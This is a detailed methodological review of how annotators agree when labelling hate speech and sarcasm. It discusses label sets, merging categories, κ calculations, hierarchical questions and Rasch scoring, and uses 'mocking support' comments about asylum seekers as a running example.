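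*Counter with Evidence!* (Nath, Kumar and Chakraborty, 2026) offers somewhat better evidence that a shared standard can extend to new material. Six annotators sorted hateful posts into five types and disagreed substantially on a trial batch of 500, especially over stereotypes and misinformation. They discussed the disputed cases and wrote down decision rules, such as counting a stereotype as misinformation if it contains a checkable false statistic. Agreement on the 500 then exceeded 0.9, which is unsurprising after a joint review of the same posts. Average κ was still about 0.915 in the main phase, which is more telling. But the same six people labelled those posts, so the figures can't show how much of the agreement came from the rules and how much from what the annotators had learned in discussion.

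A team can test whether its finished guidelines convey its standard by having people who took no part in the discussions use them to label new comments. If these newcomers agree with each other and with the original team, the guidelines contain the standard. If agreement is 0.9 within the original team but 0.5 among the newcomers, the guidelines leave out much of the standard. Röttger and colleagues' prescriptive group was close to this test, since its members were crowd workers who received the guidelines through a link. Their κ of 0.78 is lower than the Fox News pair's 0.98, but it is better evidence that written guidelines can convey a shared standard.

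## How many categories, and in what order

The label set affects how often annotators agree, as do the guidelines for using it. Researchers can change the label set in two ways, which are easy to confuse because both give annotators more to answer. They can split a category into finer ones, such as dividing "abusive" into "hate speech", "insult" and "profanity", or they can replace one hard judgement with several easier questions and work out the label from the answers. Finer categories usually lower agreement, while easier questions may raise it, although the evidence for that is limited.

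### Finer categories

*Abusive Language Detection in Online User Content* (Nobata, Tetreault and colleagues, 2016) used comments from Yahoo's finance and news pages. Annotators first decided whether a comment was clean or abusive. If they chose "abusive", they marked one or more types: hate speech, derogatory language (an attack that isn't hate speech) or profanity. Crowd workers on Mechanical Turk reached a Fleiss's κ of 0.40 on whether a comment was abusive and 0.21 on the type of abuse.

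These workers earned two cents a comment and had a shortened version of Yahoo's guidelines. Yahoo's trained raters reached much higher agreement. The last column of the table follows from the κ formula.

| | Raw agreement | Fleiss's κ | Implied chance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained raters, clean or abusive | 92% | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Trained raters, subtypes | 60% | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Crowd workers, clean or abusive | 87% | 0.40 | 0.78 |
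| Crowd workers, subtypes | 41% | 0.21 | 0.24 |

The distinction between the two groups can disappear when other researchers cite the study. *Degree based Classification of Harmful Speech using Twitter Data* (Sharma, Agrawal and Shrivastava, 2018) gives 0.401 and 0.213 as the agreement on a sample of 2,000 Yahoo comments, without mentioning crowd workers. Trained raters had also labelled those comments, as part of a larger set on which their κ was about twice these figures for both questions.

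On the first question, the gap between trained raters and crowd workers is smaller than κ suggests, since their raw agreement differs by only five or six points. The crowd workers' chance agreement of 0.78 means that they used one of the two answers only about 13% of the time, while the trained raters used both about equally. Much of the difference in κ therefore comes from the rare-category effect. On the subtypes, chance agreement was similar in the two groups, so the trained raters' advantage there looks real.

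κ fell by almost half in both groups when annotators moved on to the subtypes. Part of that drop probably comes from the scoring. If annotators had each chosen one of three subtypes, chance agreement could not have been lower than one third, yet it was about a quarter. Nobata and colleagues must have counted more than three possible answers, most likely the combinations. In that case, an annotator who marked "hate speech" and another who marked "hate speech" and "profanity" would count as disagreeing completely.

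Jo, Wesołowska and Wojcieszak (2024), in *Harmful YouTube Video Detection*, found a similar problem with videos. Three crowd workers judged whether each of 19,422 videos was harmful and, if so, assigned it to one or more of six categories: information (such as fake news), hate and harassment, addictive, clickbait, sexual and physical harms. The workers had passed a screening test and written out the six categories beforehand. At least two of the three workers called 12,668 videos harmful, but for 4,976 of these (39%), no two workers chose the same category.

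Some of that follows from the number of options. Three people always produce a majority on a yes-or-no question, but they may not when choosing among six categories. If each picked one category at random, all three would choose differently 56% of the time. If only two of them had called the video harmful, those two would differ 83% of the time. The 39% is lower than either figure, though the workers could pick several categories, which gave them more chances to overlap. A researcher who needs to know the type of harm would have to drop these videos or pay for more labels.

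Jo and colleagues also trained ten students to use the same six categories. At first, pairs of students agreed on whether a video belonged under hate and harassment only 59% of the time. After more training, they agreed 85% of the time. For clickbait, agreement rose only from 77% to 81%. Training can therefore make up for some of the difficulty of a long list, but it helps more with some categories than others.

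Splitting a category doesn't always reduce agreement. Tsou, Thelwall and colleagues (2014), in *A Community of Curious Souls*, had two people label 595 comments on TED talks. Three of the broad categories were split into a total of 19 subcategories. κ was 0.73 for comments about the speaker, 0.61 for comments about the talk and 0.51 for interaction with other commenters. It was below 0.40 for 11 of the subcategories. But people can recognise an insult fairly easily, and κ for insulting a previous commenter, a subcategory of interaction, was 0.66, higher than for interaction as a whole. For another subcategory, "any other interaction", it was 0.30. Rarity explains some of the lowest scores. κ was zero for personal anecdotes that identify with the speaker, but only about two comments were in that subcategory.

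Because of the low scores, Tsou and colleagues dropped all 19 subcategories for the second stage of their study. They kept five broad categories and added a sentiment to each: positive, negative, neutral or mixed. The simplified codebook therefore had 20 possible codes, about as many as before. Most pairs of coders agreed on the category about 70% of the time but on the full code less than half the time, partly because of sarcasm, and κ was between 0.3 and 0.4. The pair with the highest agreement then discussed the scheme, and after two more rounds they reached 0.63. That score reflects the discussion and the selection of the best pair as well as the simplification.

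### What merging does to the score

Suppose two annotators sort 100 comments about asylum into "hate", "mocking support" and "neither". The rows show the first annotator's labels and the columns show the second's.

| | Hate | Mocking support | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hate** | 20 | 6 | 1 |
| **Mocking support** | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| **Neither** | 1 | 4 | 50 |

Two people label 100 comments and agree on 78. Each labels 27 "hate", 18 "mocking support" and 55 "neither", so chance agreement is 0.27² + 0.18² + 0.55², or about 0.41, and κ is 0.63. The researcher can merge two of the categories without having the comments relabelled.

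| Label set | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate categories | 78% | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Mocking support merged into hate | 90% | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Mocking support merged into neither | 86% | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Hate merged with neither | 80% | 0.70 | 0.32 |

Merging "mocking support" into "hate" removes the 12 disagreements between those two categories, more than half of the total. Merging it into "neither" removes only eight. The combined category is also so large that chance agreement rises, so κ barely changes.

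Nobody would want the last merger, but it shows that κ can fall even when raw agreement rises. Merging can only remove disagreements, so raw agreement never goes down. With three categories, merging two is the same as scoring the third against everything else, so the table gives the κ for each category on its own: 0.80 for neither, 0.64 for hate and 0.32 for mocking support. Annotators already agreed this well on the "neither" category before hate and mocking support were merged, and the merger only hides their disagreement over mocking support.

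If the researcher merges mocking support into hate, a classifier will learn to treat ironic welcomes and open attacks as the same thing, and nobody can use the labels to count how much of the hostility is sarcastic. "Hate" would also cover comments that may not attack asylum seekers at all, so a sarcastic cheer that only ridicules the government's asylum policy would have the same label as a call to drown them. Merging the categories may be acceptable if the only purpose is to send comments to a human moderator, who can tell the difference.

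If the researcher merges "mocking support" into "neither", the sarcastic asylum comment gets the same label as sincere welcomes and neutral remarks. A classifier trained on these labels would learn not to flag such comments, which is a large loss for a gain of 0.01.

Researchers can avoid some of this loss by collecting fine-grained labels and merging them only for analysis. Strathern and Pfeffer (2022), in *Identifying Different Layers of Online Misogyny*, had two annotators label 5,000 tweets about the actor Amber Heard with eleven overlapping classes of misogyny, including personal insults, distrust and sarcasm. They expected few exact matches, so they grouped the classes into explicit and implicit misogyny, with a third group for everything else. After this grouping, α was 0.78 for explicit, 0.74 for implicit and 0.87 for the rest. These scores support conclusions about the three groups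 but can't show whether the annotators could tell sarcasm from distrust, since both count as implicit. The original eleven labels remain in the dataset, so other researchers can check this.

### One label or several

The sarcastic asylum comment pretends to support asylum seekers while insinuating that they bring crime. If a scheme has separate categories for mocking support and stereotyping but allows only one label, two annotators could notice both features and still choose different labels. They would disagree about which feature matters more, and the category definitions may not cover that.

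Sharma and colleagues sorted the harmful tweets in their own dataset into three classes by degree of hateful intent, but the classes also differ by target, so a tweet can fit more than one. Class I incites violence, usually against a group. Class II covers threats and aggressive arguments. Class III covers milder provocation, including trolling and sarcasm, mostly aimed at individuals. A sarcastic comment about asylum seekers fits Class III by its tone and Class I by its target. The annotators agreed reasonably well (κ = 0.69), but one of the published examples for Class III is a joke about catching AIDS in Africa, which isn't about an individual.

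A precedence rule can settle cases where a post fits more than one category. In Strathern and Pfeffer's scheme, a tweet that is both explicitly and implicitly misogynistic counts as explicit. Their implicit classes often appeared alongside open abuse, so many tweets containing sarcasm or distrust are counted as explicit.

Precedence rules also affect how common a category seems. In the first stage of the TED study, a comment that discussed the talk could not also count as interaction with another commenter, because Tsou and colleagues wanted to isolate exchanges that ignored the talk. Under that rule, 12% of comments on the TED website counted as interaction. In the second stage, coders could apply both codes to comments like "You're an idiot; her talk was great", and the figure was 28%. The second sample covered more kinds of talk and used the oldest comments, so the rule may not explain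 the whole difference, but anyone who compared the percentages without reading the rules would probably draw the wrong conclusion.

Letting annotators choose several labels avoids the forced choice, because each category becomes its own yes-or-no question. They can mark the asylum comment as both mocking and stereotyping. But some annotators mark every label that applies while others stop at the first that fits, so the guidelines need a rule on this too. Each category may also be rare, which can lower κ even when annotators agree on most comments.

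Scoring is also less straightforward when annotators can choose several categories. Suppose one annotator marks "mocking support" and "stereotyping" and another marks only "mocking support". If agreement requires identical sets, they disagree. If the researcher scores each category separately, as Jo and colleagues did, they agree on mocking support and disagree on stereotyping. A measure of overlap would give them one half, because they share one of the two labels used between them. The score means little unless the researcher states which method produced it.

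### Questions in sequence

A hierarchy that starts with a yes-or-no question saves time because annotators don't have to choose a type of hate for harmless comments. But a disagreement on the first question carries down to the later ones.

A paper could report any of three figures for how often two annotators agree on the type of hate. Suppose each annotator calls 25 of 100 comments hateful, with 20 comments in common, and they choose the same type for 16 of those 20. Their agreement on type is 80% if the researcher counts only the comments that both called hateful. It is 53% if the researcher counts the 30 comments that at least one of them called hateful, and 86% if the researcher counts all 100, including the 70 that both called harmless.

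In *DeTox*, Demus, Pitz and colleagues (2022) measured agreement on whether a tweet was hate speech, but not on the type of discrimination. Six students, in two groups of three, labelled 10,278 German tweets in twelve categories. If they marked a tweet as hate speech, they could also select types of discrimination, such as nationality or religion. Gwet's AC1 for hate speech was 0.73 in one group and 0.81 in the other. Demus and colleagues left out the types because these depend on the hate speech answer and would need a more complex analysis. Researchers who want to train a classifier on the types therefore have no agreement score for those labels.

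Some questions in *DeTox* apply regardless of the hate speech label. For every tweet they could understand, annotators also recorded the sentiment, the target and whether the message was explicit or implicit. An annotator who did not consider a sarcastic tweet hateful could still record that it was negative and implicit. In a strict hierarchy, the annotator would not be asked these questions after answering that the tweet was not hateful.

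In longer sequences, early errors can affect several later answers. *From Triage to Impact* (Kalhor, Kamandloo and colleagues, 2026) used seven steps to label Persian posts. Annotators first classify a post as offensive, hateful, dangerous or not harmful. They then identify the target, the tactic (such as dehumanisation), the moral values involved, the words that support these answers and the underlying narrative, and then rate the severity. Two people labelled 100 posts independently. They agreed on the first step for 81% of posts, with a κ of 0.74. They chose the same one of four severity levels only 62% of the time, although a version of κ that gives credit for near misses was 0.82.

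When Kalhor and colleagues tested language models on the middle steps, they used only posts that the reference labels marked as harmful. This makes the models easier to compare on each step, but the scores probably overstate how well the models would perform in a real moderation system. A real system has to rely on its own first answer, so if it wrongly labels a post harmless, it will never go on to identify a target.

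The order of the questions also determines which comments annotators can describe. If the asylum dataset starts with "Is this hateful?", someone who recognises the sarcasm but finds it harmless will never mark it as mocking support. Starting with "Does the writer mean this literally?" lets that annotator record the sarcasm before deciding whether it is hateful. The second order seems better for studying sarcasm, but none of these studies tried the same questions in two orders, so they don't show how much the order affects agreement.

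### Easier questions in place of a hard one

In *Annotating for Hate Speech*, Assimakopoulos, Vella Muskat and colleagues (2020) tested whether people agree more if they never have to decide what hate speech is. They recruited 24 annotators, mostly academics and students, and divided them into two groups of 12 with a similar mix of ages and genders. Everyone labelled the same 15 comments from Maltese news sites. Three incited violence against migrants, three were discriminatory without inciting anything, three were negative about someone else, three were positive about migrants and three were ambiguous.

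The first group read the definition of hate speech in the Maltese Criminal Code and answered yes or no for each comment. The second group answered a series of questions:

1. Is the attitude positive, negative or neutral?
2. If it is negative, does it target an individual or a group? If an individual, is it because of a group they belong to? Which group?
3. How does the writer express the attitude? Annotators could choose several of seven options: derogatory term, generalisation, insult, sarcasm, stereotyping, suggestion and threat. If they chose "suggestion", they also said whether it called for violence.

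The researchers then worked out a yes-or-no label from each person's answers, counting a comment as hate speech if it was negative, targeted a minority group or its members, and contained a suggestion or a threat. Raw agreement was 76.8% in the first group and 84.6% for the labels derived from the second group's answers. Fleiss's κ was 0.54 and 0.69, respectively.

Those κ values are probably mislabelled, because the paper seems to have swapped its rows for Fleiss's κ and Randolph's κ. Randolph's κ, like Bennett's S, sets chance agreement at exactly 0.50 when there are two categories, so raw agreement of 76.8% and 84.6% gives 0.54 and 0.69. The paper lists these values as Fleiss's κ and gives Randolph's as 0.48 and 0.58. If the rows are swapped, the second group still has higher agreement, but the gain in Fleiss's κ is 0.10 instead of 0.15.

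The test is also very small. Just two of the 15 comments would account for nearly all of the difference in raw agreement if the first group had split six to six on both and the derived labels for both were unanimous. Assimakopoulos and colleagues call it a preliminary pilot and say the scheme needs larger and more varied samples.

The gain, if it is real, may come from using a shared threshold rather than from easier questions. People in the first group each decided how bad a comment must be to count as hate speech. The researchers derived the second group's labels afterwards, applying one threshold to everyone's answers. The chance agreement implied by the corrected κ values suggests that the first group labelled about a third of the comments as hate speech, compared with about a quarter for the derived labels. The two sets of labels therefore seem to differ in where the threshold was set,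 as well as in how it was applied.

Deriving the label also merges categories. Annotators agreed fairly well on the attitude and the target, but far less on how the writer expressed hostility. Many of those disagreements, such as whether a comment was an "insult", "generalisation" or "stereotyping", had no effect on the final label, because only suggestions and threats count towards it. The higher score therefore doesn't show that people can use the seven options consistently. In conversations afterwards, participants said they had little experience of telling these strategies apart. Some also admitted they were tempted to call a comment negative because they disagreed with it.

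Two people could read the sarcastic asylum comment in opposite ways and still produce the same label under this scheme. Someone who took it literally would call it positive, so it would not be hate speech. Someone who saw the sarcasm would call it negative, aimed at asylum seekers and sarcastic, but if they saw no suggestion or threat in it, it would not be hate speech either. The individual answers would show that the two people understood the comment differently, which is a good reason to publish them along with the labels. The same applies when a language model fills in the checklist.

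### Ten questions and one scale

A researcher can also combine the answers into a score instead of a yes-or-no label. *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) does this for about 50,000 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. Roughly 10,000 crowd workers in the United States rated the comments, about four workers to each, by answering ten questions with ordered options on matters such as insult, dehumanisation and violence. The published data, UC Berkeley D-Lab's *measuring-hate-speech*, also includes an estimate of each annotator's severity.

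Adding up the answers would be simpler, but it would treat a mild insult and a call for genocide as equally informative. It would also make a comment look worse if it happened to go to annotators who give high answers to everything. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) deals with both problems by using a Rasch model, a statistical method that originated in educational testing. An exam result depends on how able the pupil is, how hard the question is and how strict the examiner is. Here the comment takes the place of the pupil, and the annotator takes the place of the examiner. In its standard form, the model is:

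log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

Pₖ is the probability that an annotator chooses answer k, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the answer one step lower. On the right-hand side:

- θ is how hateful the comment is.
- δ is how hateful a comment must be to get a high answer to this question. It is larger for genocide than for insults.
- α is the annotator's severity, in the examiner's sense of being reluctant to give high marks. (It has nothing to do with Krippendorff's α.)
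- τₖ is the extra difficulty of moving from one answer to the next.

For example, a comment might have θ = 1 and a yes-or-no question δ = 0.5 and τ = 0. For an annotator with α = −0.5, the right-hand side is 1, giving a 73% chance of answering "yes". For a stricter annotator with α = 1.5, it is −1, and the chance is 27%. These two will often disagree. Each disagreement would lower κ, but the model treats it as the result of a steady difference between the two people and can still estimate a single θ for the comment.

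A program estimates these values by finding the combination that makes the recorded answers most likely. This works only if shared comments link the annotators, either directly or through a chain of other annotators. If two people label the same comments and one regularly gives lower answers, the difference must come from the people. Without any link, lower answers could come from a strict annotator or a mild set of comments, and the program can't separate the two.

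The resulting scale has no built-in boundary between hateful and acceptable, so a platform that wants to remove comments still has to choose a cut-off. Researchers who only want to compare how hostile two discussions are can use the scores directly.

The model also assumes that each annotator is equally strict about every comment, which isn't quite true. Ostrowicki and Plisiecki (*Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD*, 2026) analysed 44,813 annotations of comments about people of colour. The language that went with high hate speech scores differed somewhat between white annotators and annotators of colour. One severity figure per person can't represent this difference. The difference was small, though, explaining about 1.9% of the variation that remained after accounting for the content of the comments and the average difference between the groups.

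Sarcasm is harder for the model to handle. Someone who takes the asylum comment literally will probably call it respectful and free of insults, and give low answers to most of the other questions. The model treats these as ten separate pieces of evidence that the comment is harmless, although they all come from one misreading. If two other annotators see the sarcasm and give higher answers, the comment's score will fall between the two readings.

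## Mocking or sarcastic support

Mocking support is praise or backing meant as ridicule, as in the sarcastic asylum comment. To label it, an annotator has to decide whether the writer is being sarcastic, who the target is, and whether the comment is hateful or ordinary political criticism. Annotators may disagree on any of these, and even when they agree on all three, they may choose different labels.

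### Three judgements about one comment

The wording of the asylum comment doesn't prove that it is sarcastic. Readers infer the sarcasm because they assume that nobody could believe that more asylum seekers make the streets safer. Price, Gifford-Moore and colleagues (2020) point out in *Six Attributes of Unhealthy Conversations* that this inference depends on what annotators consider obviously untrue, which is one reason sarcasm divides annotators from different countries. For example, their annotators, none of whom lived in Iran or Turkey, labelled the comment "Iran and Turkey are the BEST places to be a woman!" sarcastic with 72% confidence.

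The target is harder to identify. The asylum comment may mock asylum seekers, the government that admits them, or people who insist that immigration has no effect on crime. The comment about Iran and Turkey may criticize how the two governments treat women or sneer at Muslims in general. Both comments are too short to rule out any of these readings.

Whether the asylum comment is hateful depends partly on its target. Under most definitions, ridiculing a government is political criticism, while hinting that asylum seekers are criminals demeans a group. But the writer may be doing both, mocking the government's policy by insulting the people it admits. An annotator who is sure that the government is the target could therefore still label the comment hateful. Guidelines need a rule on whether an insult to a group counts as hateful when the writer is mainly criticising someone else.

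### "Support", "sarcasm" and "hate" as rival options

Suppose three annotators all read an apparently supportive comment about asylum seekers as a sarcastic insult, and they must choose one label from a list that includes "support", "sarcasm" and "hate". One chooses "sarcasm" because it is the most specific description. Another chooses "hate" because they think the insult matters more than the tone. The third chooses "support" because they think the labels describe the literal wording. A researcher would see a three-way split and might conclude that the comment was ambiguous, although all three annotators understood it the same way.

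Allowing only one label per comment can lower agreement considerably. In a hypothetical set of 100 comments, 20 are both sarcastic and hateful, 20 are only hateful, 10 are only sarcastic and 50 are neither. Two annotators understand every comment identically, but for the 20 that are both, each picks "sarcasm" or "hate" at random. On average they will disagree on 10 comments, and κ for "sarcasm" will be about 0.69. Each will also label only about 20 comments as sarcastic, although both know that 30 are. If they instead answered separate yes-or-no questions about sarcasm and hate, κ would be 1 for both.

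Published label sets classify sarcasm differently. *AHA-Memes* (2026), a dataset of Arabic memes, defines sarcasm as a type of non-hateful content that targets institutions or general behaviour, and puts ridicule of a group in a separate category, "mocking". Annotators would therefore label the asylum comment "sarcasm" if they thought it was about the government and "mocking" if they thought it was about asylum seekers. *Latent Hatred* (2021) instead classifies irony as a type of implicit hate speech, because hate groups often use it to disguise their views.

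*Hateful Messages* (Fillies et al., 2023) includes the category "disguise as irony" in its scheme for labelling teenagers' messages on the chat platform Discord. In the example given, the writer hopes to be a welfare recipient in the next life in order to "chill". The joke relies on the idea that people on welfare are idle, so it could also fit the scheme's "negative stereotyping" category.

### Three ways to label mocking support

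A researcher could add mocking support to the label set as its own category. No hate speech dataset seems to have a label called "mocking support" or "sarcastic support", so nobody can say how well people would agree on it. Two existing categories come close. *Cracking the Code* (2025), which classifies the coded language in Chinese hate speech, has a category for words of praise that mock individuals or groups. In *iSarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy (2019) asked Twitter users for sarcastic tweets they had written, and a linguist sorted these into types. One type, "satire" (82 of the 777 sarcastic tweets), covers tweets that appear to support someone but contain disagreement and mockery. However, satire need not involve a group (in the published example, the writer pretends to believe that the moon landings were fake), and there is no agreement score because only one linguist sorted the tweets.

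Another option is to ask about sarcasm in a separate yes-or-no question. *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), a dataset of Bengali social media posts, has separate questions for hate and sarcasm. *Beyond Binary Classification* (2026), a paper on sexism in videos, treats irony as a rhetorical device and records it separately from the sexism label, partly because people also use irony to respond to sexism.

The remaining option is a rule to label the intended meaning. In *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations*, coders followed such a rule when they counted ironic agreement as disagreement. Their α scores were modest:

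| Label | English | Danish |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the post above | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Hateful | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Constructive | 0.45 | 0.36 |

All six figures are below Krippendorff's minimum of 0.67. They can't show whether the rule on irony helped, because nobody labelled the same replies without it and the paper has no separate score for ironic replies. The coders could also answer "unclear", and 23% of the English replies and 36% of the Danish ones ended up with that label for agreement. The researchers then dropped the English tweets on which coders had split three ways, about 11% of the total, and these may have included many of the replies with the most debatable tone.

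The three options preserve different information. The next table shows how an annotator would label four kinds of comment under each option. Where an option needs a single label, the table uses the four categories of the asylum dataset (hateful, supportive, neutral and unrelated).

| What the annotator thinks the writer is doing | With a "mocking support" category | With separate questions | With a rule to label intent |
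|---|---|---|---|
| Sincerely welcoming asylum seekers | Supportive | Not sarcastic, not hateful | Supportive |
| Pretending to welcome asylum seekers, to ridicule them | Mocking support | Sarcastic, hateful | Hateful |
| Pretending to praise asylum policy, to ridicule the government | Mocking support | Sarcastic, not hateful | No good fit |
| Openly attacking asylum seekers | Hateful | Not sarcastic, hateful | Hateful |

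A single category for mocking support would combine sneers at asylum seekers with satire about the government, which a moderator would want to treat differently. A rule about intent separates the two, but it gives sarcastic and open attacks the same label, as merging mocking support into hate also does. Asking separately whether a comment is hateful and whether it is sarcastic distinguishes all four combinations. These questions would still group satire about the government with sarcasm that defends asylum seekers, unless annotators also recorded the writer's stance.

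Labelling comments by their literal meaning rather than their intended one would raise agreement but misplace the sarcastic comments. In *Predicting Different Types of Subtle Toxicity in Unhealthy Online Conversations*, Gilda, Giovanini and colleagues (2021) scored the comments from Price and colleagues' dataset with a program that rates wording from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive). Sarcastic comments averaged +0.10, the highest of any type, while comments labelled healthy averaged +0.04 and hostile ones −0.18. These averages are fairly close to neutral, but they suggest that literal labels would often count sarcasm as approval. It may be worth recording both meanings, since a comment with positive wording and negative intent is, more or less by definition, mocking support.

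### Restating the comment before labelling it

*SarcasTraps* (Metin and Keküllüoğlu, 2026) combines a separate sarcasm question with a rule about intent. Its annotators labelled 479 entries from the Turkish site Ekşi Sözlük about Greeks, Jews, Israelis, immigrants and refugees. They had to work out what a sarcastic writer meant before deciding whether the entry was hateful. One entry, under a title about Syrians' "invasion" of an Istanbul beach, calls the Syrians brothers and asks whether they don't deserve to enjoy the beach after a tiring war. The annotators labelled it both sarcastic and hateful. Another entry answers the question of whether Freemasons or Jews rule the world by naming minibus and taxi drivers, and they labelled it sarcastic but not hateful.

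Agreement was fairly high, with an α of 0.66 for sarcasm and 0.76 for hate speech. It would probably be lower on ordinary comments, because Metin and Keküllüoğlu chose the entries by hand and were two of the three annotators. They also say that hate and sarcasm rarely occur together clearly enough to label reliably, so their hateful sarcastic entries are likely to be clearer than most.

The rule also assumes that a comment has one intended meaning. One annotator could restate the asylum comment as "asylum seekers make the streets dangerous", which is hateful under Metin and Keküllüoğlu's definition because it is a negative generalisation about a group. Another could restate it as "the government is wrong to say that its policy is safe", which isn't hateful under that definition. If annotators wrote down their restatements, the researcher could at least see where their interpretations differed,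 and could then specify in the guidelines which restatement to prefer when both are plausible.

### How well people agree on sarcasm

Agreement on sarcasm varies widely between datasets. *Getting Reliable Annotations for Sarcasm in Online Dialogues* (Swanson, Lukin and colleagues, 2014) reports one of the lowest scores, for debates on subjects such as gun control and evolution. *#MeTooMA* (Gautam, Mathur and colleagues, 2019) reports one of the highest, for tweets about the MeToo movement against sexual abuse. The scores in the table are α, except for Oprea and Magdy's, which are κ for pairs of annotators.

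| Study | Annotators | Sarcasm | Other labels on the same comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swanson and colleagues | Crowd workers with no definition | 0.23 | Disagreement 0.68 |
| Price and colleagues | Crowd workers with a brief definition | 0.34 | Hostile 0.36, dismissive 0.31 |
| Oprea and Magdy | Crowd workers | 0.36 to 0.39 | None |
| Metin and Keküllüoğlu | Three native speakers with a rule about intent | 0.66 | Hate 0.76 |
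| Gautam and colleagues | Three subject experts with detailed guidelines | 0.80 | Relevance 0.92, stance 0.90, hate 0.78 |

In the online debates, five to seven workers judged each of 10,003 replies and could see the post it answered. They agreed much more on whether a reply disagreed with the post than on whether it was sarcastic. This is a good reason to ask about stance and sarcasm separately, so that disagreement about sarcasm doesn't reduce the reliability of a fairly reliable stance label.

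Swanson and colleagues later collected 25 new labels for each of 600 replies, and α for sarcasm rose to 0.39. The choice of replies is a likelier cause than the number of annotators, since adding annotators makes α more precise but not systematically higher. Based on the earlier labels, the researchers had deliberately included 100 replies that seemed clearly sarcastic and 100 that seemed clearly not. The new workers were also highly qualified by Mechanical Turk's standards. Neither round tested whether a definition would improve agreement.

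Extra labels made the majority vote more stable. With three labels per reply, the majority vote on 37 of the 600 replies differed from the vote with 23 labels. With seven, 17 differed. But a stable majority can still be narrow. One user replied "And this is a bad thing?" to a post accusing gay activists of trying to normalise homosexuality. None of the first six workers thought the reply was sarcastic, but about half of the next 25 did. Swanson and colleagues suggest that the writer may have been ambiguous on purpose, in which case adding annotators would not settle whether the reply was sarcastic.

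Price and colleagues experimented with definitions for the Unhealthy Comments Corpus, a dataset of about 44,000 reader comments from a Canadian newspaper, in which 588 crowd workers answered questions about the comments' tone. In small trials, more precise and comprehensive definitions did not improve agreement or the quality of the labels. Questions without explanations, such as "Is this comment dismissive?", did not work best for every attribute either, so the researchers briefly explained the attributes that people found confusing. They don't give figures for the trials, but the result is similar to Wessel and colleagues' finding that longer explanations of media bias made little difference.

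The final definition called a comment sarcastic if it uses irony to mock or show contempt, or if its intended meaning differs from the literal one. Workers had often confused humour with sarcasm, so a note added that not all humour is sarcastic. The researchers also mixed in test comments with known answers and removed workers who got too many wrong. Even so, α was only 0.34, partly because only 4.3% of the comments were labelled sarcastic. If individual workers used the label about that often, they agreed on roughly 95% of comments.

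The MeToo dataset shows that a rare category can still get a high agreement score. Only 220 of its 9,973 tweets (about 2%) were sarcastic, and α was 0.80. By the same calculation, two annotators would have disagreed on fewer than one tweet in a hundred. Gautam and colleagues credit clear instructions and their annotators' expertise. All three annotators had advanced degrees in clinical psychology and gender studies, and they had practised on examples and suggested changes to the guidelines. They could also give a tweet more than one label, so they didn't have to choose between sarcasm and hate. The study can't show how much each of these advantages contributed, and the three experts may have shared conventions that aren't in the guidelines.

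Even with these annotators, agreement was lower on sarcasm and hate than on stance and relevance. Sarcasm should make stance harder to label, because the literal and intended positions differ. But so few tweets were sarcastic that annotators could have disagreed about the stance of many of those tweets with little effect on the overall stance score of 0.90.

Annotators can also agree with each other and still misunderstand the writer. Oprea and Magdy could check this because the writers had said which of their tweets were sarcastic. Three crowd workers judged part of the collection, and the researchers took the majority vote. The majority missed 26 of the 87 sarcastic tweets (30%). Of the 111 tweets that the majority called sarcastic, the writers had meant 50 seriously (45%). Annotators told to label intent are therefore labelling their best guess at it. That may be enough for a moderator,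 since other readers have to guess too.

### Political criticism or ridicule

Pournaki and Olbrich (2026), in *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X*, had to separate harsh criticism from ridicule in German political tweets. They used the label "antagonization" for tweets that portray someone as an enemy or demean them, including through ridicule. They used "criticism" for objections to actions or ideas that still treat the opponent as legitimate, and "none" for everything else. The two researchers independently labelled 1,000 randomly chosen tweets and disagreed on 256 (κ = 0.57).

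After discussion, 330 tweets were antagonizing, 169 were critical and 501 were neither, which implies chance agreement of only about 0.40, so rare categories don't explain this score. When one researcher chose "criticism" and the other "antagonization", they usually disagreed about where criticism ends and ridicule begins. Pournaki and Olbrich mention sarcastic descriptions and the accusation of "panicmongering" about Covid. Such an accusation is an objection to what someone did, but it also makes them look ridiculous. The two researchers also often disagreed about whether a tweet contained implicit criticism or none at all.

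The codebook already covered sarcasm. Annotators were to label a sarcastic tweet as criticism or antagonization if it clearly conveyed either, and to choose "none" if they couldn't identify the stance or target. A tweet that did both counted as antagonization. These rules apply once an annotator has understood the tweet, but the two researchers had trouble with understanding it. Both are native speakers who know German politics and had written the definitions, so unfamiliarity with the material or the rules probably doesn't explain the difficulty.

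Under these rules, the asylum comment could receive any of the three labels. An annotator who sees a dig at asylum policy would choose "criticism". One who sees a slur on asylum seekers would choose "antagonization", since the codebook counts negative generalisations about groups. One who can't tell would choose "none", which is also the label for a sincere welcome. Choosing "none" in doubtful cases reduces the risk of false accusations, but it also leaves ambiguous sarcasm unidentified in the results. A separate "sarcastic, target unclear" option would identify those tweets.

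### What the thread, the author and emoji add

Seeing the rest of the discussion can make sarcasm much easier to recognise. In one of Swanson and colleagues' examples, a user quotes a news report about a student who killed a suspected burglar with a samurai sword. The reply laments that a total ban on civilian guns would have prevented the killing. On its own, this could pass for sincere support for gun control, but the report makes the mockery fairly obvious because no gun was involved. Even with the report provided, only two of the first five workers called the reply sarcastic, although the 25 later workers agreed that it was.

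Price and colleagues showed workers each comment alone, although most were replies to other comments. Pournaki and Olbrich also judged each tweet alone, which they list as a limitation. None of these studies had people label the same sarcastic comments with and without the thread, so the effect of context on agreement remains unmeasured. The English and Danish study compared classifiers with and without the preceding post. The best model's average score rose only from 81.6% to 82.0%, but this result may not apply to people.

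An author's earlier posts might help too. If the person who wrote the asylum comment had spent months campaigning against a local asylum centre, a sincere reading would be hard to believe. Oprea and Magdy describe several sarcasm detectors that use an author's past tweets in this way. But annotators who see an author's history may start to judge the person and find hostility in harmless comments. If they are shown it, the guidelines should limit its use to working out what an ambiguous comment means.

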